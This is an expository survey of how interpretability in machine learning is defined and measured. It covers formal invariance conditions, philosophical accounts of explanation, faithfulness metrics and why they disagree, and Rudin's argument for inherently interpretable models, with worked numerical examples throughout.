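One problem is the number of inputs to check. A complete table for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would have $2^{100}$ entries, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Both papers mistakenly claim that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about $10^{80}$. The claim would become true at 266 pixels. The mistake doesn't change the practical conclusion, since a computer that checked a billion images per second would still need about 40 trillion years.

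The second condition, information invariance, deals with this by compressing the input. It requires a much smaller set of variables $Z$ that keeps everything relevant to the output $Y$:

$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the information that the full input $X$ provides about $Y$ once we know $Z$. If it is zero, we can ignore $X$ and check the match on $Z$ alone. For example, classifying cats and dogs does not require the brightness of each pixel. If ten yes-or-no properties are enough, the table shrinks to 1,024 rows.

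The model still has to compute those ten properties from the pixels, and it may score "has pointed ears" based on the furniture in the background. A user who only checks the 1,024 rows would never find out. The third condition requires the properties to have the right meaning for every object they cover, but confirming that for every image seems to require the large table again. Compression makes the model's final step easy to check but moves much of the difficulty to the step that computes the properties.

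The third condition, concept-closure invariance, concerns the translation between the model's variables and the user's terms. If the two differ in meaning, a match on some inputs may be a coincidence. The paper defines a concept as a pair $(T, M)$, where $T$ is a set of descriptions and $M$ a set of objects. $M$ has to contain exactly the objects that fit every description in $T$, and $T$ exactly the descriptions true of every object in $M$. A translation is sound if it preserves this relationship. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words pick out the same objects. Translating it as "un" (one) would be unsound even if every black object in a small sample happened to be a one.

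Soundness is harder to ensure than this suggests. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose Latin concept names are swapped, so that "nulla" (zero) is active for ones and "unum" (one) for zeros. If the translation also swaps the two, every prediction matches, but anyone who relied on the usual meaning of the Latin labels would misunderstand the model. Developers cannot tell from the data alone which labelling to use, so they need further information, such as a probe that compares each concept with examples that people have labelled.

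The fourth condition, structural invariance, requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. A user who can predict the outputs may still not know how the model behaves in general, for example whether raising an input can ever lower the output. The paper considers it critical that medical risk scores be monotonic, so that a worse value on a risk factor never lowers the score. An unconstrained neural network does not guarantee this, so the paper does not count it as interpretable in that setting, however accurate it is.

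People can correct a model that satisfies the conditions and ask counterfactual questions about it, as well as predict its behavior. With a concept bottleneck model, for example, a doctor who sees that the system has wrongly scored "fever" as absent can correct the score and get a new prediction. The doctor can also ask what the model would have predicted for the same patient without the fever. Answering this requires inferring the unobserved background conditions from what happened, changing the concept in a copy of the model and recomputing the output. The 2026 paper shows how to write corrections, counterfactuals and the matching of a model's concepts to a person's as one kind of probabilistic inference, so in principle a single algorithm could handle all three.

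The best argument for a precise definition is that researchers who know which condition a model violates also know what to change. According to the paper, work on concept-based models has concentrated on giving concepts the right meaning and neglected the structure of the step from concepts to output. The paper argues that mechanistic interpretability has the opposite weakness, because its internal features do not match human concepts and are too numerous for anyone to take in.

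### A model that one person can follow and another cannot

The 2026 paper illustrates the fourth condition with exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model gives the probability

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x_1, x_2) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number $z$, called the log-odds, into a probability. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

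One user, a student, can reason only with linear formulas for the log-odds, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Another user, a researcher, can also use a piecewise-linear term, $\max\{0, x_1 + x_2 - 1\}$, which equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Let $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = -2$. The student can match the first three rows of the table below with only one linear formula, $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$. The researcher uses $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 8\max\{0, x_1 + x_2 - 1\} - 2$.

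| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model's log-odds | Student's | Researcher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 6 | −2 |

When both inputs are 1, the model gives a probability of about 0.12, but the student expects more than 0.99. No linear formula can match the model on all four input pairs. In any linear formula, the log-odds at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to the same total as those at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whereas in the model these totals are −4 and 4. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

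The result depends heavily on how we describe the two people. The researcher's formula has four adjustable coefficients, and two binary inputs have only four possible combinations of values, so she can match any log-odds. Every model of this form with two binary inputs is therefore interpretable to her, and the condition can rule out a model only when there are more inputs.

The student may already have the concept "exactly one of them" and only lack a word for it. If we write this concept as a variable $d$, the model's log-odds are $4d - 2$, which is linear in $d$. If the translation may use $d$, he can follow the model without learning a new kind of reasoning. The third condition (on vocabulary) and the fourth (on reasoning) are therefore less separate than they look, because a richer vocabulary can make up for simpler reasoning.

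### What the definition leaves to the user

Applying the definition requires knowing how the user reasons. The 2026 paper describes users by properties such as linearity and sparsity, "which are assumed to be given". But real people understand some linear formulas and not others, and they get better with practice. Finding out what a loan officer can reason about takes the kind of experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, so a formal definition cannot replace those experiments, although researchers could use it to decide what to measure.

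The equation also leaves out time. Barbiero and colleagues set out to capture the informal definition in Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), which wanted users to predict a method's results "correctly and efficiently", but their equation covers only correctness. The bank's linear model with 5,000 features, for example, takes about 14 hours to compute by hand. A user who can reason with linear formulas and knows what the features mean satisfies the equation for this model, but would never compute it by hand. It would be sensible to include a size limit in the description of the user, but somebody would have to choose the limit, just as Lipton had to leave open what counts as a "reasonable" time.

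Another difficulty with the first version of the definition is that it makes every function interpretable if we may choose any user. If the user reasons exactly as the model does and the translation changes nothing, the two paths are identical. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, and reply that not every user can easily understand it. This is a fair reply, but it means that calling a model interpretable is uninformative until we name the user.

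The second version disqualifies feature attributions such as SHAP and integrated gradients because they score the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller set of variables that keeps the relevant information. It also disqualifies sparse autoencoders, because they place no clear structure on how the learned features lead to the output, and decision trees that split on individual pixels.

The case against attributions is stronger for images than for small models. The function $10x_1 + x_2^2$ from the worked example has only two inputs, so nobody needs to compress them. The four conditions also describe models, whereas an attribution is information about a model. A list of scores does not satisfy the conditions, but it could help someone build the mental model that the first condition requires.

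The 2025 paper has a better objection to post-hoc explanations. Suppose someone explains a model by training a simpler one to imitate it. The user's predictions have to match the simple model, and the simple model has to match the original, so there are two matches to verify. Such explanations can still have value, but they add the risk that the simple model doesn't match the original. The paper also counts sparse autoencoders as a way of finding a translation after training. The new structural condition excluded them a year later, so anyone who rejects that condition has no reason to accept the exclusion.

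### Whether this refutes Murphy

Barbiero and colleagues describe their 2025 definition as "not universal". The 2026 paper claims more. In reply to Murphy, it argues that the definition allows for differences between users "without abandoning mathematical universality", because three of the four conditions refer to a human user.

Whether this works depends on what "universal" means. A passenger walking through a train has one velocity relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Velocity still has a universal definition, which covers both cases once we specify what the motion is relative to. Similarly, if Murphy only meant that no single formula could cover every user, a formula with a variable for the user would be a counterexample, provided that it captured interpretability correctly.

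But Murphy could have meant that no formula can tell us how interpretable a model is without reference to an audience. On this reading, the 2026 paper supports him. It gives the example of a model that is interpretable to one person and not to another, and no fact about the model alone determines whether it is interpretable. People who hold that interpretability is relative to an audience should therefore welcome the definition as a more exact statement of what they already believe. They have to give up only the claim that this relativity makes an exact definition impossible, which doesn't follow from their view.

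Lipton's view that "interpretability" covers several concepts is harder to accommodate, because those concepts differ in more than their audience. One of his three kinds of transparency concerns the training procedure. Two identical models could come from different procedures, one that provably converges to a unique solution and one with no such guarantee. The four conditions give the same result for both models, whichever user we choose, but Lipton would say that one model has a kind of transparency that the other lacks. Defenders of the definition could answer that the guarantee is a fact about training, not about the model. That may be right, but it settles the dispute by excluding an established use of the word.

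The 2026 paper answers the objection that its list may be incomplete by saying that the framework is extensible, so researchers can analyse a newly found property and add another symmetry if they need one. This is reasonable for a research programme, but it weakens the hypothesis that four conditions are sufficient, because adding a fifth would concede that they are not. The sufficiency of the list remains a conjecture until someone shows systematically that the properties people want from interpretable models follow from the four conditions, which the paper asks other researchers to do.

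### Other routes to precision

Another approach is to start with models that nearly everyone calls interpretable and ask what makes them so, as the philosopher Tim Räz has done for linear models and decision trees. In a linear model, each weight is the amount the output changes when its input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In a decision tree, we can follow a case through a series of questions to the answer. These are different ways of understanding a model, and a clear account of one does not apply to the other.

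Räz also looks at more flexible models that keep some of this clarity. A generalized additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. The worked example $10x_1 + x_2^2$ has this form. We can plot the contribution of $x_1$ as a straight line and that of $x_2$ as a curve, and read each plot without considering the other input. Adding a term like $x_1x_2$ would prevent this, because the effect of each input would then depend on the other. Räz concludes that we can say clearly what interpretability is in particular cases, even though models achieve it in different ways.

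This approach leads to several precise definitions rather than one. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes kinds of interpretability by the part of machine learning we want to explain and the part we use to explain it. One researcher might explain a prediction by the model's parameters, another by mislabelled examples in the training data. Räz adds that people may want to compare models or datasets as well as inputs. For instance, a bank's customer may ask why this year's model rejected an application that last year's model would have approved. Changing the application would not answer that question.

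In *What Is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue that existing philosophical accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks, as they do to any other scientific phenomenon. In their view, complexity does not stop something from being an explanation. For example, a complete record of the calculations that led from an image to a diagnosis explains the diagnosis, even if no one can follow the calculations.

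People usually lack an explanation they can understand. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher define interpretation as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. For example, someone interprets the record of a model's calculations by replacing it with a short decision tree. The new explanation may preserve the structure of the old one or only approximate it, and it may cover all of the model's behaviour or a small part.

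This definition separates two complaints about neural networks: that nothing explains their outputs, and that an explanation exists but nobody understands it. It is also easy to satisfy. Almost any explanation can become slightly more understandable to somebody, so almost any network would be interpretable to some extent. The definition again depends on a person, because it uses the word "understandable" without saying how to measure it. Many engineers would also hesitate to call a list of billions of multiplications an explanation.

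Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) narrow the target instead and define only mechanistic interpretability. For them, it is the practice of producing explanations of neural networks with four properties:

- They are model-level, so they explain the network itself and not the larger system around it.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network, such as its internal activity.
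- They are causal-mechanistic, so they trace how one step in the network brings about the next. A correlation between inputs and outputs is not enough.
- They are falsifiable, so an experiment could show them to be wrong.

A LIME explanation seems to fail the second and third conditions, because its weights are those of a simple model that imitates the network, and they may not correspond to anything inside the network. Some researchers also require every claim to specify the exact causal quantity it is about.

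Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness in terms of more than the output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it implies match those in the network. Suppose a network sorts lists of numbers. One researcher thinks it repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, and another thinks it sorts each half and then merges them. Both explanations predict every output, so both satisfy Barbiero and colleagues' equation, but at most one is right about how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition distinguishes them because the partly sorted lists along the way would differ.

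None of their four properties refers to a user. They treat the idea that people can understand the explanations inside neural networks as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they consider necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. An explanation could therefore meet all four conditions and still be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. The 2025 equation has the opposite gap, since a user can predict every output while being wrong about what happens inside. An engineer who wants to repair the sorting network needs an account of its internal steps that is both correct and understandable, and neither definition guarantees both.

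## How interpretability is measured, and whether the measures agree

Different measures of interpretability should tend to agree if the term names one property, but a model could do well on one measure and badly on another if the term covers several. Comparing measures can therefore help settle the dispute over definitions, although measures can also disagree because one of them is faulty.

### Three levels of evaluation

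Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they are to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation studies real users doing their real task. For a diagnostic system, researchers would count the errors doctors make when diagnosing patients with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to measure how much explanations written by people help, as a baseline. This kind of evaluation tests the goal directly, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

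Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Lay people can do these tasks, so studies can be larger and cheaper. But the results don't show whether the explanation helps with the actual job. For example, a lay person may correctly predict a medical model's output without realizing that it makes no medical sense.

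Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for interpretability. Researchers can compute a proxy for thousands of explanations, but it gives no direct evidence that anybody understands them. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. They list matching proxies to applications as an open problem.

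### Experiments with people

Forward simulation measures simulatability by how accurately participants predict a model's outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used it in a series of randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. The models made identical predictions and differed only in the number of input features and whether participants could see how the model worked.

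Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped, and people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think information overload was the likely cause.

So the clear model was more interpretable when measured by simulation but less so when measured by error detection. People who define interpretability as predictability, as Barbiero and colleagues do, could reply that only the simulation task measured interpretability. People hope to use interpretability to catch mistakes, but catching them also depends on attention. This reply defends the definition, but it weakens one of the main reasons for wanting models that meet it, which is to catch their mistakes.

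Later studies have also found that explanations do not reliably help. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) cites two user studies from 2021, one on human-AI team performance and one on AI-assisted decisions, as evidence that explanation methods may not be useful in particular applications.

### Deletion tests

Most other measures are proxies for faithfulness. A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, or replaces them with reference values, and checks how far the output falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common form. Two of them are

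$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output being explained, and $R$ is the set of features that the explanation singles out. $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model relied on the features in $R$, and low sufficiency, because those features alone nearly reproduce the score.

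In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 4)$, the output is 26. Here $R$ is the top-ranked feature, and we delete features by setting them to zero. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 10 and a sufficiency of 16. Shapley values rank $x_2$ first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 16 and a sufficiency of 10, so they score better on both criteria. The criteria have to agree here because the effects of the two features add up, so deleting a feature lowers the output by exactly the amount that feature produces alone.

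When features interact, the two criteria can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Deleting a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table shows the results for three pairs of features.

| Features in $R$ | Score without them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 |
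| 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 |

Features 3 and 4 are the best pair by comprehensiveness, and features 2 and 3 are the best by sufficiency. Features 1 and 2 are the worst pair on both measures, even though deleting either of them alone has a larger effect than deleting feature 3 or 4 alone.

Other tests disturb features without deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the output when researchers add random noise to the top-ranked features. In the running example, the gradient scores higher on PGI if the noise is small, because the output changes by 10 per unit of $x_1$ and only about 8 per unit of $x_2$. Comprehensiveness also disturbs the top-ranked features, but it gives the opposite result because it moves them by a different amount.

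Deletion also creates strange inputs. A loan application with an income of zero may be unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the score may only show that the model handles odd applications badly. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, addressed this by trying several replacement values for text, layout and images. It measured the model's performance with between 10% and 80% of the features replaced at random. Another option is to retrain the model without the deleted features, but that tests a different model.

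### Infidelity and sensitivity

Infidelity tests the scores themselves, whereas deletion tests use only their ranking. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The model is $f$, the input is $x$, and $\Phi(f,x)$ is the list of attribution scores. The perturbation $I$ lists the amount to subtract from each feature. The product $I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)$ multiplies each score by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds the results to give the predicted fall in output. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared difference between the two over perturbations drawn from the distribution $\mu_I$, so a perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

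The formula requires scores per unit of input, and the gradient is already per unit. The Shapley value of $x_2$, relative to zero, is 16 for a change of four units, or 4 per unit if we spread it evenly. Both methods give $x_1$ a score of 10 per unit, so they differ only on $x_2$.

| Change in $x_2$ | Actual fall in output | Gradient predicts | Shapley value predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3.9 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
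| From 4 to 0 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

For the small change, infidelity is 0.0001 for the gradient and about 0.15 for the Shapley value. For the large change, it is 256 for the gradient and 0 for the Shapley value. The choice of perturbation therefore determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds for other models too. If the perturbations change one feature at a time and shrink towards zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. If they remove random groups of features, with a particular probability for each size of group, the best explanation gives the Shapley values once we multiply each score by its feature's value. Infidelity is really a family of measures, and several well-known methods are each optimal for some member of it. (Researchers can also compute new explanations by minimizing infidelity directly.)

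Averaging over both changes in the table does not give a neutral comparison, because the result depends on how much a large change should count. The average infidelity is 128 for the gradient and 0.08 for the Shapley value, because squaring makes the error on the large change dominate. If we instead measure errors per unit of change before squaring them, the averages are close, at about 8.0 and 7.6. It is also hard to tell whether an infidelity of 0.15 is good. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, finds that few metrics come with clear thresholds for a good explanation.

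Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r}\lVert \Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\rVert.$$

Here $y$ is any input within a distance $r$ of $x$, and the double bars measure distance. In the running example with $r = 0.1$, the gradient $(10, 2x_2)$ changes by at most 0.2, and the per-unit Shapley scores $(10, x_2)$ by at most 0.1. But a method that returned $(10, 10)$ for every input would have a sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues point out that the optimal explanation by this measure is always a useless constant, so low sensitivity is worth having only if infidelity is also low. They found that moderately smoothing an explanation over nearby inputs lowered both infidelity and sensitivity in most cases. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses infidelity to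 measure faithfulness and max-sensitivity to measure robustness.

### Models whose mechanism is known

When researchers know how a model works, they can compare an explanation with the right answer. Barr and colleagues did this for linear models, taking the true score of feature $i$ to be $x_i c_i$, its value multiplied by its coefficient.

This still requires a choice of definition, because $x_i c_i$ is the feature's contribution relative to zero. In Ancona and colleagues' example, an investor deciding where to put the next dollar would consider the coefficients $c_i$ the right answer. People who know exactly how the model works can still disagree about what an attribution should report.

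### Scores for internal explanations

Explanations of a network's internal parts have their own measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) report in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to their paper on definitions, that researchers mainly judge sparse autoencoders by accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy is how closely the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity, or how well the network performs when the reconstruction replaces that activity. Simplicity usually means having few active features. An autoencoder can reconstruct the activity well even if some of its features have no causal role.

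For circuits, researchers use three criteria. A circuit should be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. It should be complete, meaning that it still matches the model after researchers switch off the same parts in both. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the model and $F$ a measure of how well a set of parts performs the task, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

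should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. It should also be minimal, so each part has to make a large difference to $F$ after researchers remove some set of the other parts.

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and either can produce the behaviour alone. A circuit containing only A is faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we switch off A, the full network can still produce the behaviour using B, while the circuit cannot. Adding B makes the circuit complete. B also meets the minimality criterion, because the behaviour depends on it once A is off. Researchers who removed only one component at a time from the full network would have concluded that neither mattered. Satisfying all three criteria is harder for larger circuits, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is not always possible.

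### The explanatory-virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a more general way to choose between explanations. They mention two research groups that studied the same task and published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. Their framework collects "explanatory virtues", which are properties that they consider signs of truth, from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

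- The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, which is the probability $P(x_T \mid E)$ that an explanation $E$ gives to the observed data $x_T$. Another is co-explanation, which is how much better $E$ accounts for observations together than separately. If $E$ gives two observations a probability of 1/2 each but implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the co-explanation is $\log 2$.
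- From Thomas Kuhn come consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch comes the requirement that explanations be falsifiable and hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity.
- The nomological tradition, which goes back to Hempel, values explanations that appeal to general laws.

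Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate how well four methods take account of each virtue. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and falsifiability. It does poorly on general laws and on unifying different observations, because researchers usually study circuits one at a time. They consider compact proofs promising, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee with a shorter computation. In 2025 nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

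The framework gives no overall score, and the explanatory virtues it covers can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity often do. Simplicity alone has three measures that may rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice among them an open question. Neither the framework nor their definition requires that a doctor or loan officer be able to understand the explanation.

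### Whether faithfulness metrics agree

Even measures of faithfulness, a narrower concept than interpretability, disagreed in early tests. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues reported in 2020 that several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and that the method ranked highest on one metric was often ranked lowest on another.

Barr and colleagues then compared three metrics on five tabular datasets: PGI, an ablation score and bottleneck distance. The ablation score is based on how much the model's performance falls as researchers disturb features in order of importance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the others. They generated explanations with three methods and four kinds of reference input, and added random scores as a control. The metrics showed "little consensus" in how they ranked the explanations.

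A further experiment suggests that some of this was due to bad metrics. The researchers took explanations known to be correct and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. Every metric should have shown the explanations getting steadily worse, but only the ablation score did. Bottleneck distance could not reliably detect the damage until about half the explanations were matched to the wrong cases, and PGI did not change consistently in one direction.

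PGI also depended on its settings. On one dataset, the best reference input changed twice as the number of disturbed features increased. With one type of noise, PGI ranked random scores above a real explanation.

Bottleneck distance has a different problem. It rewards explanations for resembling the others, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one. In a case study, Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* also found no correlation between two measures of quality and how much attribution methods agreed.

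More recent results are mixed. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight datasets with 17 metrics, a much larger comparison than Barr's. Five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them. Two other metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. But monotonicity gave nearly every explanation a score of zero, and infidelity gave almost identical scores to 11 of the 13 methods. The researchers judged both unsuitable in this setting. Their lack of correlation is not evidence of a second concept of faithfulness, because metrics that barely distinguish between explanations cannot be expected to correlate with the others.

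The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the metrics used the same replacement values, and the ones that agreed work by disturbing features and measuring how the output changes. Occlusion, the method rated most faithful, scores features in much the same way.

Another comparison found intermediate agreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from a method's explanations and measures how well that predictor matches the original model on new data. For a given dataset and model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, which checks whether attribution scores track the effects of replacing groups of features.

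The measures agree less on explanations in words. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of explanations across four language models answering a set of common-sense questions. If each metric had passed half the explanations at random, they would have disagreed on 50%.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. One classified about 83% of the 10,276 cases as faithful and the other about 70%. They agreed on 73% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 depending on the type of hint in the test.

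### What agreement would show

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons measures might disagree. Researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness. They may share a concept but specify it differently, for example by choosing small or large changes to the input. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but make errors in measuring it. In the running example, the measures disagree because their specifications differ, since both infidelity scores are exact. PGI's failure on the shuffled explanations looks like a measurement problem.

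Shanklin and colleagues think differences in specification best explain why their eight criteria disagree. All eight check an explanation's claim against the model's outputs, but a list of scores does not determine what that claim is. On this view, faithfulness is a single concept, but it is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.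 Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this notice but fail in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns each an effect of zero. The purpose of the notice therefore gives reasons for and against each rule but doesn't fully determine which to use.

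This account works well for the criteria it covers, but Shanklin and colleagues chose criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. These criteria leave out Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, which also covers the network's intermediate states and seems to be a different concept.

Whether metrics agree does not settle whether they measure a single concept. Height and weight correlate strongly across people but are separate properties. Metrics can also agree for purely mathematical reasons, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do on every additive model. Better evidence would come from a design that Campbell and Fiske proposed for psychological tests in 1959, which measures several properties, each by several methods. If faithfulness is one property, a deletion test of faithfulness should correlate more strongly with a different kind of faithfulness test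 than with a deletion test of another property.

Some researchers now focus on making disagreements between metrics visible. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form where a metric's developers would record what it measures, how someone could game it and how it relates to other metrics. When metrics disagree, the developers would also have to state which property takes priority for the intended use. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) argues against using faithfulness as the only criterion.

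Faithfulness metrics do not test whether people understand a model, so even perfect agreement among them would not settle the wider dispute about interpretability. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues bear on that dispute more directly. In them, two measures of how well people understood the same models gave opposite results.

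## The case for relying on one well-chosen method

Faithfulness metrics often differ on which explanation method is best, so their scores alone rarely justify using one method and ignoring the rest. Supporters of a single method have four other arguments: people should use a model that needs no separate explanation, derive the method from axioms, match it to the user's question, or commit to it before anyone sees the results. These arguments do not always support the same method. For example, the axioms that single out Shapley values make them unreliable for some common questions.

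### Using a model that is its own explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using black boxes with post-hoc explanations for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. If an explanation matched such a model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

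An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

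Her argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole model, but not all post-hoc explanations do that. In the running example, the gradient of $10x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 4)$ is $(10, 8)$. These two numbers are the exact rates at which the output changes with each input at that point, although they couldn't replace the model. An explanation can leave things out without being wrong about what it includes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe explanations as simplifications that are accurate enough to be useful.

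Rudin replies that an explanation can leave out so much that it no longer explains anything. She shows heatmaps of the pixels that led an image classifier towards "Siberian husky" and towards "transverse flute" for the same photograph, and they look almost identical. Even if both heatmaps correctly show which pixels the network used, they don't explain why it chose "Siberian husky".

Her alternative is only attractive if interpretable models predict well. She reports that they often do when the data is a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of prior offences. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

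- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If people enter 1% of the factors incorrectly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

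CORELS looks for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Problems like this are hard to solve in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

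Rudin also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model she helped develop won one of the prizes. Her other example is her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

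These examples come largely from her own projects, so they show that accurate interpretable models can exist, but not how often they do. She also expects such models on theoretical grounds, because a dataset often allows many equally accurate models, some of which may be simple. But she accepts that building an interpretable model takes expertise and computing time, and that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the features are raw pixels or sound.

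Rudin also expects interpretable models to make flaws easier to find, but experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cast doubt on this. A defender of Rudin could reply that an auditor with a day to study a four-line model would do better than the participants, who probably suffered from information overload.

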